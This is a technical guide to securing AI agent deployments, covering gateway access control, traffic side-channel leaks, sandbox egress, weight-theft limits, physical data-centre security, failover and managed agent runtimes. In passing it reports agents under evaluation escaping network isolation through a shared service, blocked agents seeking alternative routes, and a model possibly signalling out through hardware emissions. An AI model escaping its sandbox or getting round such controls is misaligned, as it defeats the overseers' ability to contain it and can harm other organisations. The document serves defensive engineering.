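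Mutual authentication doesn't detect a hijacked agent, because the agent still has its genuine certificate. Each service must also limit what each identity may do. Dehghantanha links overly broad tokens to attackers moving between systems, and weak authentication between agents to attacks that spread from one agent to others. An agent should treat a message from another authenticated agent as information to check, since the sender may have been hijacked by a malicious document it read.

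### Who may send the agent a message

A gateway receives messages from users and other agents and passes them on. Nvidia's testers spent six months attacking agents, and the most common failure they found was missing access control at the gateway. Several agents held the credentials of individual users but answered anyone on the company network, so one employee could act with another's permissions. Agents that ignored unauthorised people were much harder to attack.

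The gateway should identify the caller before any text reaches the model, because text can influence the model as soon as the model processes it. Accepting anyone logged in to the company network would admit too many callers. If messages arrive through a chat app, the gateway has to check the sender's account, because the app's own connection is genuine no matter who wrote the message.

An agent may have wider access than the person using it. Podala Narasimha proposes a token that names both the user and the agent, and tool servers that allow only actions that both are permitted to take. If a clerk who handles dental claims asks for a cancer patient's file, the database denies the request, even though the agent could open the same file for someone else.

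Programs often accept connections from their own computer without a login, on the assumption that these are harmless. Anthropic recommends treating such connections like requests from the internet. This applies both to a server in a data centre and to an agent on a home computer.

### What encrypted traffic still reveals

Encryption hides the content of a message but not its size or timing. With the encryption that most websites use,

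encrypted size = original size + a constant.

The size and timing of network traffic reveal more with language models because many services send an answer piece by piece as the model produces it. Anyone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider, sees a sequence of sizes and delays that depends on the text. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), researchers have used such patterns to reconstruct 27% of a chatbot's responses and infer the topic of 53%.

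McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tried to detect one topic in the traffic of 28 models. They sent each model 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each many times, along with more than 11,000 unrelated questions. They then trained a classifier on packet sizes and delays, and measured its performance with a score that combines how many target conversations it finds with how many of its alarms are correct. It scored at least 98% for about half of the models. They also estimated that if only one conversation in 10,000 was about the topic, an observer could pick out 5% to 20% of these conversations with no false alarms for 17 of the models. That estimate extrapolates from a much smaller test, so real traffic could be harder to classify.

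Agents add further patterns because tasks differ in their number of model calls and their pauses for tools. AgentPrint, the method in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), scored 0.866 out of 1 at identifying which agent had produced a piece of traffic. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 2,838 runs of agent teams working on ten types of task, including medical questions and contract analysis. Their classifier identified the task type correctly up to 90.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With traffic from only one agent in the team, it was still right 66.5% to 78% of the time.

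These results come from a laboratory, where the classifier knew all ten types in advance and every agent used the same small model. Its accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when it was tested on teams organised differently from those it had learned from. But when Pouryousef and colleagues removed all information about message sizes, the classifier still identified the task from the remaining patterns in 54% to 59% of cases, so adding random padding to messages would not hide what agents are doing.

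McDonald and Bar Or tested several defences. On GPT-4o mini, which was hard to protect, random padding lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending tokens in groups of five lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%, although grouping worked much better for most other models. Inserting fake packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3% and doubled or tripled the traffic. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random padding.

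A simpler option for the insurer is to have the model server send each answer in one piece, since nobody watches the claims agent's answers appear word by word. An observer could then no longer see the sizes and delays of individual tokens, but could still see the total length of each answer and the timing of calls. Keeping the model server and the agent in the same private network would hide those from outsiders too, but not from whoever runs the network.

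### Shared services as part of the boundary

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating got past network isolation through a shared internal service and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the lack of direct internet access "proved insufficient" when workloads could exploit services that had other connections.

In August, OpenAI announced changes based on the assumption that an attacker may control any single workload, service or machine. Outgoing traffic from its research clusters may go only to approved destinations, and OpenAI is closing indirect routes through shared services, cloud systems and private links. High-risk workloads are not allowed any internet access, direct or indirect. If they need web content, they can get it only from a service that keeps stored copies. OpenAI decides case by case whether other research workloads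 may fetch live pages through that service.

Network gateways and separate firewalls enforce these limits. Further controls are meant to stop a workload or a compromised service from changing its own restrictions or opening a new route out. Approved connections also go through systems that look for intrusions, stolen data and unusual volumes of traffic.

OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, with separate layers of network isolation at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster. It is isolating, restricting or replacing the services these sandboxes can reach. It is also adding sensors on host machines, traps that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and a way to shut down evaluations quickly. It will regularly use its own models to search the environment for weaknesses.

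Much of this was still in progress when OpenAI described it, and the company published no test results. The September escape from another OpenAI test environment means the new controls either were not yet in place there or failed. The design still addresses the right weakness. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) also traced the whole escalation to one shared service with more access than it needed.

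Operators should treat every shared service as part of the sandbox's boundary. If the sandbox can reach a package server and the package server can reach the internet, a flaw in the package server gives the sandbox internet access. Operators should list every service the sandbox can contact, then everything those services can contact, and continue until they find nothing new. Any route that leads outside needs the same protection as the sandbox's own connection.

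The insurer could divide its package server in two. One part downloads approved packages from the internet and copies them to the second part, which the sandboxes can read and which has no route out. Sandboxes should not be able to write to the second part, because agents can pass data to each other through a service that many of them can write to. The name server and the log collector need similar limits. The egress proxy has to keep its internet connection, so the insurer should patch it fastest and review it most closely.

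### What bandwidth limits can protect

A bandwidth cap limits how fast data can leave, and

time to copy = size ÷ speed.

At 1 MB per second, sending a terabyte of model weights takes 11.6 days, while sending a 2 KB credential takes about 2 milliseconds.

| What leaves | Size | At 1 MB per second | At 10 KB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 TB | 11.6 days | 3.2 years |
| Short summaries of 100,000 claims | 200 MB | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 5.6 hours |
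| One scanned medical file | 5 MB | 5 seconds | 8 minutes 20 seconds |
| A credential | 2 KB | 2 milliseconds | 0.2 seconds |

A cap can therefore give the operator days to notice someone copying large model weights. It suits model servers because their normal output is small. A thousand sessions each receiving 50 tokens per second, at about 4 bytes per token, need only 200 KB per second as plain text.

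The cap on outgoing data has to apply to all routes combined. If each machine had its own limit of 1 MB per second, an attacker using 100 machines could copy out a terabyte of weights in 2.8 hours. With a combined limit of 1 MB per second, it would take 11.6 days. An attacker could shorten that to 2.9 days by first rounding the weights from 16-bit numbers to 4 bits, which would shrink them to 250 GB but reduce the model's quality somewhat. The delay is useful only if an alarm on total volume goes off in that time and somebody can cut the connection.

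No practical traffic cap protects a credential. To delay the theft of a 2 KB credential by a day, the insurer would have to limit traffic to one byte every 43 seconds, which is too slow for the agent to work. A diagnosis, an encryption key and the order for a false payment are also too small for a cap to stop. The effective ways to protect credentials are to keep them out of the sandbox and make them expire quickly. A strict cap could slow the theft of a whole archive of medical records, but it would not prevent the theft of a single patient's file.

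### How much usefulness a strict list costs

Davidovich and colleagues gave 12 coding agents 89 tasks, with and without restrictions, to measure how the restrictions affected performance and cost. The strictest policy allowed access to 205 internet domains, made most system files read-only and removed administrator rights. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, depending on the agent, and the average cost of a task rose by 16% to 167%. The agent whose success rate fell least had the largest increase in cost.

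The network list accounts for only part of this, and the experiment doesn't show how much. Seven tasks became impossible under the full policy, but only one because of the list alone. The standard solutions used 30 outside domains, 21 of which were not on the list. For the other tasks, agents could still get an equivalent file or package from a permitted site, but finding it took effort. Blocked connections affected 500 runs, more than any other restriction, and those runs averaged 10.5 blocked attempts each.

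Few agents gave up early. More ran out of time or finished with a wrong solution. In two tasks that Davidovich and colleagues studied closely, the median cost roughly tripled, nearly always because the agent built missing tools from source code or looked for substitute data. This persistence is useful in programming, but it also leads blocked agents to look for other routes, which is another reason to test the rules with determined attempts to get around them.

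Some of these drawbacks are avoidable. The proxy in this test refused connections without an explanation, whereas the one in *Avalon-M1* returns the reason, so programs fail at once and the agent can stop trying. The *Avalon-M1* proxy also has an audit mode that only logs what it would have blocked, so an operator can find missing sites before enforcing the list. It can also allow more sites while the sandbox is being set up, then switch to a stricter list before the agent's first command. The system in the *Beam Model Technical Report* redirects package requests to internal copies, so agents can install software with less outside contact.

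Restrictions can also make an agent more useful by reducing the need for supervision. After Anthropic gave its coding agent a sandbox with the network off by default, users saw 84% fewer requests for permission. When a program in that sandbox needs access to a new site, the user can refuse it, allow it once or allow it permanently. That may suit a programmer, but a claims clerk has little basis for judging a web address, so the insurer's security staff should decide.

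The claims agent would probably lose much less than the coding agents did. Programmers need packages and documentation from sites that nobody can fully predict, while the insurer already knows which hospitals send it invoices. When a new hospital joins, someone has to add its billing site to the list, and until then the agent can pass that hospital's claims to a clerk.

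## Physical protection of sites and hardware

The egress proxy, the key service and the hypervisor run on physical machines, and someone who can open the rack can bypass many of the rules they enforce. Physical protection controls who can touch, remove, replace, power or destroy the equipment.

Many software guarantees depend on physical protection. Disk encryption protects the data on a disk that a thief removes, but if the server unlocks its own disks at start-up, a thief who takes the whole server also gets the key. A firewall can't inspect traffic that leaves through a mobile modem plugged in behind it. Append-only logs protect against an intruder with an administrator's login, but not against one who carries off the only disk they are stored on. Even trusted execution environments fail against an attacker with an interposer on the memory bus.

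### The layers of a data centre

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, has a family of physical and environmental controls whose numbers begin with PE. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, lists which of these controls are in each of its three classes, B, C and D. Each class includes all the controls in the one before. The table draws on FedRAMP's *Physical and Environmental Protection (PE)*.

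| Layer | What the provider has to do | Lowest class |
|---|---|---|
| Entry (PE-2, PE-3, PE-8) | Keep a list of authorised people, check them at the door, escort visitors and record visits | B |
| Alarms and cameras (PE-6) | Monitor entry with intrusion alarms and surveillance equipment | C |
| Racks (PE-3) | Check permission again at the equipment itself | D |
| Deliveries (PE-16) | Approve and record parts that enter or leave | B |
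| Power (PE-11) | Bridge a power cut for long enough to shut down properly or switch to another supply | C |
| Long power cuts (PE-11) | Keep essential functions running on an alternate supply | D |
| Cooling (PE-14) | Keep temperature and humidity within set limits | B |
| Fire (PE-13) | Detect and suppress fires with systems that have their own energy source | B |
| Water (PE-15) | Have shut-off valves that work and that key staff can find | B |
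| Location (PE-23) | Consider physical hazards when choosing the site | None |

The catalogue also lists round-the-clock guards, lockable casings and double-door entrances as additions that no class includes. It leaves many details to the provider, such as how often to review the entry logs, so two compliant data centres can differ a lot. A deployer should therefore ask what the provider chose. Locked racks matter most in a shared building, where technicians from other companies work in the same hall.

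NIST covers staff vetting, maintenance and disk disposal in separate control families. Maintenance deserves particular care because it gives outsiders a legitimate reason to handle the hardware. Before a technician opens a server, the operator can move its workloads elsewhere and remove its cryptographic keys. Someone should stay with the technician and record each part that goes in or comes out.

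A failed disk may still hold readable records, but the operator can't overwrite it if it no longer responds. Overwriting is also unreliable on solid-state drives, which keep spare copies that ordinary software can't reach. If the operator encrypted the disk from the start, destroying the key is enough. Otherwise the operator has to shred the disk, even if doing so forfeits a warranty replacement.

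### What changes with AI accelerators

Most of these measures are the same for any data centre. Clusters of accelerators (the GPUs and similar chips that run models) differ from ordinary servers mainly in power, cooling and the price of their parts. The claims agent's databases and tool sandbox run on ordinary servers, so these differences affect only its model server.

An ordinary rack draws about 10 kW. Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs draws about 120 kW, so a battery that can run the ordinary rack for ten minutes would run this one for 50 seconds at best. That leaves little time for an orderly shutdown, so the harness should save each session's state elsewhere while the session runs.

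Air can't easily carry away the 120 kW of heat that one of these racks produces, so they use liquid cooling. If the cooling loop holds 100 kg of water and stops losing heat, the water warms by 30 °C in under two minutes. The pumps therefore need backup power as much as the computers do. Leaks are a greater risk than in an air-cooled hall, and closing the main valve to stop a leak also stops the cooling. Separate valves for each rack limit the outage to the rack that leaks.

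GPUs can cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and one person can carry several. A GPU's memory loses its contents without power, so a thief normally gets the hardware but not the data it was processing. Location tags, locked casings and checks at the exit make theft harder. All three are in NIST's catalogue, but FedRAMP includes none of them in its classes.

### Checking hardware before it runs

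An attacker can also tamper with a machine before it reaches the building. The first software to run on a server is its firmware, which manufacturers build into the main board, disks, network cards and GPUs. Malicious firmware can survive a full reinstall of the operating system. Signed firmware and Secure Boot protect the start-up process.

1. The manufacturer signs the firmware. The chip holds a public key, or a hash of it, that nobody can change later.
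2. When the power comes on, unchangeable code in the chip checks the signature and refuses to run firmware that fails.
3. The firmware checks the program that loads the operating system, and that program checks the kernel.

An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the chip also has to refuse versions below a set minimum. None of this helps if an attacker changed the chip itself in the factory. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) warns that a back door in the chip can bypass every other mechanism. This draft standard is for AI developers that expect attacks by the most capable states.

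Under the draft, these developers should keep an inventory of suppliers, ranked by how critical their parts are, and extend security requirements to subcontractors. The developers should inspect critical parts before first use and periodically afterwards, using X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. They should also test a sample of accelerators to check that the host can't read protected memory, attestation works and the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

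Testing a sample is likely to find a faulty batch but unlikely to find a single sabotaged machine. If an attacker has altered one server in 1,000 and the buyer tests 50 at random, the chance of finding it is 5%. The insurer could not afford X-rays anyway, but it can buy from authorised sellers, compare serial numbers with the order, reject deliveries with broken seals and check every machine's firmware version against the manufacturer's list.

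### RAND's five security levels

The American research organisation RAND proposed five security levels for model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level is defined by the attacker a system should be able to stop, and includes all the measures of the levels below it. The table lists only the physical measures.

| Level | Attacker | Physical measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A cloud provider's ordinary data centre |
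| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Guards, entry for authorised people only, visitor logs |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Guards or locks at all times, frequent searches for intruders and hidden devices |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | More guards and sensors, a log of every entry, no devices near the weights, basic shielding against eavesdropping |
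| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone who enters, rigorous inspection of devices, most communication disabled in hardware |

Physical measures make up only a small part of each level, and RAND warns that strength in one area doesn't compensate for a gap in another. For example, guarding a building does little to protect weights that an engineer has also copied to a laptop.

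The levels come from the literature and interviews with 32 experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top levels. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. The upper levels are therefore informed but untested judgements. RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to change that. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues is the first version of its standard. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so the draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips.

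The draft adapts American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form an enclosure without gaps, and windows and wireless devices are normally forbidden. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two doors that can't both be open at once. Two people with the highest level of vetting must be present at all times, and everyone else, including a supplier's technician, needs an escort.

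The draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires racks that process the most sensitive models to have metal shielding that cuts the power of escaping radio signals ten-billion-fold. This is partly because an advanced model might vary its own hardware's emissions to send messages out. The draft otherwise has no measures specifically against misaligned models. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough without government help.

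RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies five similar levels to the methods behind AI systems, which someone can reveal in a short conversation. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay published by the American think tank IFP, argues that market forces won't be enough to reach SL5 and proposes a national effort with government support. In *Security*, an undated talk, the SL5 draft's lead author estimated that most leading AI companies were between SL2 and SL3.

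Most agent deployers don't need the upper levels. If the insurer uses a developer's model over the network, it has no weights to guard. If it runs a public model, RAND sees no value in protecting one copy of weights that anyone can download. The insurer still has to protect its medical records and any private fine-tuned weights. For these, the SL2 measures, plus the SL3 measures against insiders, are a sensible benchmark.

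A deployer needs a higher level of protection if it hosts a developer's secret weights on its own premises, since a thief will choose the least protected copy. It may also need one if a foreign state would want the agent's data or access, for example because the agent works on weapons or a power grid.

RAND's security levels cover protection against theft, not availability, so a deployer could meet SL3 and still lose everything in one fire. Preventing theft and preserving availability can conflict, because each extra copy kept in case of destruction is another copy that could be stolen.

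### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, during Iran's retaliation for American and Israeli strikes, drones hit Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. According to a Reuters report carried by Tuoi Tre News, this was the first time military action had disrupted a major American technology company's data centre. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility.

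AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, groups of data centres with separate power and networks, so that customers' services can keep running if one zone fails. AWS first announced that objects had struck one zone and started a fire, and that it expected to restore connections there within several hours. According to an AWS notice quoted by 404 Media, the fire department had switched off both the main power and the generators.

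A day later, AWS confirmed that drones had directly struck two sites in the Emirates and that another drone had landed near a site in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). Water from fighting the fires caused further damage. Two of the three zones in the Emirates were badly impaired. AWS said the third kept running, but some of its services suffered because they depended on the other two (quoted on the status page of Securiti, an AWS customer, *Major Service Disruption*).

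Backup generators and fire suppression protect against accidents, but here the generators could not help and the water caused further damage. Better equipment inside the building would probably have made little difference. Customers needed a copy somewhere else, and for some the nearest region was a poor choice. The software company Kong tried to move its services to Bahrain, but important AWS services there weren't responding (Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026)). Red Hat advised its customers to recover from remote backups in other regions, ideally in Europe (Red Hat's *AWS Outage* (2026)).

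Customers who had not prepared could not always do so afterwards. The database company MongoDB reported in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that its customers' workloads in Bahrain could not be changed, moved, backed up or restored.

In September, AWS announced that it could not restore data stored only in one of the Emirates' zones. Haranas reported that the Bahrain region was effectively offline. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) described permanent losses of customer data in both countries. AWS said most customers had resumed work in other regions from backups or from data they could still copy. It is replacing the damaged infrastructure but has given no date for reopening. *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the Emirates are considering underground data centres.

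### Why two sites can fail together

Suppose the insurer runs its claims agent at two sites, and each is down 0.1% of the time, or 8.8 hours a year. If their failures are independent, the chance that both are down at a given moment is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. That amounts to about 32 seconds a year.

Now suppose some failures have a shared cause that takes down both sites at once. If *p* is the share of time each site is down and *s* is the part due to the shared cause, then

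time both are down ≈ *s* + (*p* − *s*)².

| Part of each site's downtime with a shared cause | Both sites down, per year |
|---|---|
| None | 32 seconds |
| 1% | 6 minutes |
| 10% | 53 minutes |
| All | 8.8 hours |

Even if only a tenth of the downtime has a shared cause, the sites fail together about 100 times as often as the simple calculation predicts. A third site exposed to the same cause would barely help, since *s* stays the same, so the insurer gains more by removing shared causes than by adding sites.

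Placing sites far apart can prevent a war, flood or power grid failure from disabling all of them at once. It does not protect against a faulty software update that reaches every site on the same day, or the failure of a login service they all use. Agents add other shared dependencies, so if two sites call the same developer's model server or fetch credentials from the same vault, a failure there stops the agents at both.

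### Moving a half-finished task

A simple web service can often fail over, or switch to another site, by sending the next request there. Failover is harder for an agent because it may be halfway through a task, with a long history, working files and a pending payment. Suppose the insurer's main site fails just after the harness orders a payment and before it records the bank's response. The second site needs six things to continue safely.

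1. **A current log.** The harness should write each planned action to a log at both sites before acting, and add the result afterwards. Waiting for a copy on another continent might add 100 to 200 milliseconds per action, which is small beside the time an agent usually waits for the model. The working files and the list of completed payments need copies too.
2. **Protection against two agents doing the same task.** A broken connection between the sites looks the same as a dead site, so both could carry on with the claim. Each takeover should therefore get a higher number, and the program that checks payments should refuse requests with an older one.
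3. **A way to settle unfinished actions.** The log shows a planned payment and no result. The harness should check the claim's reference number in the payment system before paying again. If it can't find out whether an action happened, as with a posted letter, a person should decide.
4. **Keys and credentials.** The insurer can't read its encrypted backups if the only key service was at the lost site. The second site also needs its own credentials, so that the insurer can cancel the old ones.
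5. **The same limits.** The second site should have the same sandbox settings, the same list of permitted destinations and a model that the insurer has tested. In an emergency, staff may be tempted to open the network just to get things working.
6. **Reserved capacity.** Many customers look for machines at once after a large outage. Justin Copie, who runs the cloud company Innovative Solutions, told Haranas that capacity for running AI models is already scarce.

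The second site doesn't need the KV cache, because the model server can rebuild it from the log.

The insurer should rehearse the switch by cutting off the main site during a test payment. If the second site can't yet meet all six conditions, it can offer a reduced service. During the March outage, Kong first brought back a read-only version of its control system, which customers could use but not change. The claims agent could likewise keep reading and summarising claims while payments are on hold, since paying a claimant a day late is easier to fix than paying twice.

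## How requirements differ between cloud and on-premises deployments

An insurer that keeps its machines in its own building has to supply the guards, spare parts and firmware updates itself. If it rents from a cloud provider, the provider supplies these, but the insurer shares hardware with other customers and depends on the provider's staff. Many agents use both, because the model, the sandbox and the databases can each run in a different place.

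### Six hosting arrangements

| Arrangement | What it is | What the insurer still runs |
|---|---|---|
| Finished service | A vendor sells a complete claims agent and operates all of it | Staff accounts and the choice of data to send |
| Managed agent runtime | A provider supplies sandboxes and session handling, and sometimes the agent's loop | The agent's code or settings, its permissions and network rules |
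| Rented machines | A provider rents out virtual or whole machines | The operating system and everything above it |
| Private cloud | Software creates virtual machines on request, on hardware reserved for one organisation | The cloud software too, unless a contractor does |
| Own data centre | The insurer owns the machines and controls the building | Everything |
| Air-gapped site | The machines have no network connection to the outside | Everything, including each transfer in or out |

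Cloud deployments include finished services, managed runtimes and rented machines. On-premises deployments use hardware on the organisation's own site, for example in a data centre or a private cloud built there. A private cloud in a provider's building keeps other tenants off the hardware, but the provider's technicians can still physically access it.

### What a cloud adds and what it supplies

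Sharing cloud hardware with strangers requires stronger isolation than sharing on-premises hardware with colleagues, usually a microVM or a full virtual machine for each session. Cloud deployment also makes a target of the control plane, the set of interfaces that create, configure and delete machines, networks and permissions. Anyone with the right login can use a cloud control plane from anywhere. An attacker with an administrator's login can copy a disk, open a firewall or delete a backup without breaking out of a sandbox.

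Agents can reach the control plane too if their credentials allow it. An agent on Amazon's AgentCore runtime has a set of permissions called its execution role, and any code in the microVM can get that role's credentials, according to AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*. If the role is allowed to change the runtime's settings, a hijacked agent can loosen its own limits. AWS's command-line tool generates broad permissions meant for testing, and AWS warns customers not to use them in production. It also recommends that the role have no more privileges than the people who can call the agent.

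Podala Narasimha adds that a separate platform team should own the link between an agent's identity and its cloud permissions, so that an agent with write access to its own part of a cluster can't widen its permissions. The insurer should also keep its logs and backups in a separate account, where the agent's administrators can't delete them.

A cloud customer's choice of region determines where its data is stored and which disasters threaten it, but not every region offers every service. The newer version of AWS's microVM runtime is available in ten regions, including Frankfurt, according to AWS's *microVMs*. Microsoft's comparable service started its 2026 preview in four regions, none in Germany, so an insurer that had to keep medical records in Germany could not have used the preview at that point. Customers also have to choose who controls the encryption keys. AWS's AgentCore encrypts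 stored data with keys that AWS owns unless the customer selects a different key.

A large cloud provider does security work that few insurers can do as cheaply. AWS patches the operating system kernel under every agent, and also the language runtime if the customer uploads only code. A customer that supplies a container image has to rebuild it with each security update.

Redundancy in the cloud is not fully automatic. Microsoft tells customers of its agent service that disaster recovery depends on their setup and the resources they provision, and the strikes in the Emirates showed the risk of storing data in only one zone.

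Customers who rent machines get less of this work done for them, and the amount varies by provider. Podala Narasimha compared the managed Kubernetes services of three large clouds in late 2026. Google offered ready-made sandboxes with gVisor, and Microsoft offered Kata virtual machines. Amazon had no managed sandbox for its Kubernetes service, so customers had to install and patch gVisor or Kata themselves. Amazon's built-in network rules also couldn't filter by site name. Google's and Microsoft's could, but Google's filter handles at most 50 addresses per name, and Microsoft's may slow down above about 1,000 requests per second from one pod.

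### The defaults of three managed runtimes

AgentCore gives each session its own microVM. By default, it stops the microVM after 15 idle minutes or eight hours in total, then clears the memory and discards the files, according to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*. Customers can attach storage that persists between sessions, but its file permissions don't restrict the agent during a session, because the agent is the microVM's only user and passes every access check. Marking the insurer's fee schedule read-only in that storage therefore wouldn't stop the agent from changing it.

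AgentCore doesn't check which user a session belongs to. Suppose the insurer's claims website calls the agent on behalf of all clerks through one AWS identity. A clerk who sends a colleague's session number would enter that colleague's session, including the medical records open in it. The website has to choose the session number based on the clerk's login and never accept one from the browser. Giving each user or group a separate AWS identity is safer still.

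The newer version of the runtime starts each microVM from a snapshot of an agent that has already finished loading. This makes start-up fast, but every session also contains whatever the agent loaded before the snapshot, including any password its code read.

Since August 2026, AWS has also offered to run agents on ordinary virtual machines in the customer's account, for long tasks in which several agents share a folder (InfoQ, 2026). The isolation there is much weaker. According to AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances*, agents that share a machine can read each other's credentials, so they must all trust one another. An agent that the customer runs with administrator rights gets its own machine but can stop the software that collects its logs. AWS can still shut the machine down from outside.

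Microsoft (2026) released its hosted agents as a public preview in April. They also run each session in its own virtual machine and stop it after 15 idle minutes, but Microsoft saves the session's files for up to 30 days and restores them when the user returns. This helps with an insurance claim that takes two weeks, but it leaves medical records in storage that the insurer may not know it has.

A less obvious gap in the network design is that rules on the proxy for tool calls don't restrict code that contacts a website directly. Microsoft's *Deep dive into Foundry Agent Service networking* explains that calls to registered tools go through this proxy, which is reserved for the customer's project, while the agent's other traffic leaves through the microVM's own network connection. The insurer therefore has to put a firewall on that connection too. Microsoft's *Agent Service and network access*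 notes that private outbound networking requires the service's standard setup, not the basic one.

Each microVM also takes an address from the customer's network. A network with 32 addresses supports only about 17 sessions at once, and upgrades temporarily use more addresses. Microsoft gives no warning when addresses run low, and new sessions fail when none are left.

Anthropic gives each session a fresh Linux container. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* describes two network modes. "Limited" blocks all outside sites except those the customer lists, and "unrestricted" allows nearly all. Environments created through the API start out unrestricted, while those created in Anthropic's Studio tool start out limited, according to Anthropic's *Cloud sandbox reference*. Shell commands also run without approval by default. Pluto Security inspected the service and found strong protection against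 bypassing the network proxy, but called the default configuration "maximally permissive".

In limited mode, another setting lets the agent install software packages by giving it access to a list of sites. Anthropic maintains the list and can change it, and it includes GitHub, where an attacker can have an account. The claims agent needs no new packages during a session, so the insurer can install the required packages beforehand and leave the setting off in the environment that handles claims.

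| | AWS AgentCore microVMs | Microsoft hosted agents | Anthropic Managed Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session runs in | Its own microVM | Its own microVM | Its own container |
| Data after the session | Erased unless the customer adds storage | Files kept for up to 30 days | History kept until the customer deletes it |
| Outbound network | Public or private, as the customer sets it | Private only with the standard setup | Unrestricted if created through the programming interface |
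| A limit to plan for | No check of which user owns a session | 50 sessions at once per region unless Microsoft raises the quota | No contract for American medical records |

### When the model is outside and the tools are inside

Many companies want to use a leading model that they can't run themselves, but don't want to send their files to its developer. They can leave the model in the developer's cloud and run the agent's tools in their own network. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* explains how this works.

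1. The insurer's software creates a session, and Anthropic puts it in a queue.
2. A worker program in the insurer's network asks the queue for work and downloads the agent's skills and memory.
3. Claude, running at Anthropic, requests a tool call. The worker runs it locally and sends back the result.
4. Claude uses the result to choose the next call.

The worker makes only outgoing connections, so the insurer doesn't have to open its firewall to incoming connections. But every tool result goes to Anthropic, because Claude needs it to continue. If the agent opens a medical record, the text of the record goes to Anthropic too. When Anthropic announced the arrangement, it said that files "don't leave", which is true of files the tools process locally but not of text that a tool returns. Podala Narasimha lists this route among the risks that remain with all seven layers of the architecture in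 place, since an agent has to be able to contact its model.

The insurer can send less data to the model by running a program in the sandbox that adds up 200 pages of invoices and returns only the treatments and totals, with a case number instead of a name. This doesn't work for a doctor's letter that the model has to interpret.

The insurer's firewall also doesn't limit Claude's web search and page-fetching tools, which run on Anthropic's servers, and neither do the network settings of a self-hosted environment. An administrator who has blocked all outside sites at the firewall still has to turn these tools off or give them their own list of sites.

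The worker proves its identity with a key that lets it take sessions from the queue and submit results. A thief with this key could receive the agent's requests and answer them with false results. Anthropic can detect unusual use but can't know that a key has leaked. If the customer revokes the key, the thief loses access at the next request. The key should stay in the program that starts the sandboxes, because each sandbox needs only the secret for its own session, which Anthropic issues separately.

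If the insurer marks a memory store read-only, the worker will not write to it and Anthropic rejects changes, but shell commands in the sandbox can still alter the local copy. Later steps of the same session may then read the altered version. An insurer that needs to prevent this has to run the agent without a shell or any other tool that can write to the sandbox's files.

The agent is available less often because it needs both the model service and the insurer's own site. If each is down 0.1% of the time, independently of the other, the agent is down for about 17.5 hours a year, compared with 8.8 if it needed only one.

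Alternatively, the sandbox can stay at Anthropic and connect to a database inside the company through a tunnel that the company opens from its side. This setup suits an agent that makes a few small queries. The claims agent works through whole files, so its sandbox should be close to them.

As of December 2026, no part of Anthropic's Managed Agents is covered by a HIPAA business associate agreement, the contract that American law requires for handling patients' records. An American health insurer therefore cannot use any version of Managed Agents for those records, including the one in which the whole agent service runs on the customer's infrastructure and the customer stores the session data. The insurer would have to run its own harness and find a model provider that signs such an agreement.

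### What the owner of the machines takes on

Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute* advises companies that host their own agent sandboxes to assign engineers to set them up and maintain them. A company that also owns the hardware has to follow security notices for the firmware of each board, disk, network card and GPU, and for the GPU driver, the hypervisor and the kernel. Many firmware updates need a restart, so the company has to move workloads elsewhere first.

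Keeping an on-premises deployment running through failures and updates requires spare capacity. If four GPU servers share the work and one fails, the other three must take over its share, so each can normally run at no more than 75% of capacity. To also withstand a failure while another server is out for an update, the limit is 50%. Owners who run their servers closer to full capacity will tend to postpone updates, which leaves known flaws unpatched for longer.

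Insiders also pose a greater risk on premises. At a small company, one administrator may control the hypervisor, the encryption keys, the logs and access to the server room, and could read medical records and then delete the evidence. An insurer can reduce this risk by giving the keys and the logs to different people. Outside technicians who maintain equipment remotely need the same supervision as those who come to the server room.

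Older company networks are often flat, meaning any machine can connect to any other. This may have been tolerable when the machines ran only software the company had chosen, but the insurer should divide its network before installing the agent.

Owners also have to control access to their model servers, and many fail to. Ollama, a popular program for running open models, accepts connections only from the computer it runs on by default. Changing one setting opens it to the network, and it has no built-in login. In February, LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counted 12,269 Ollama servers that anyone on the public internet could use without a password. Visitors could run the models and in some cases copy private fine-tuned weights.

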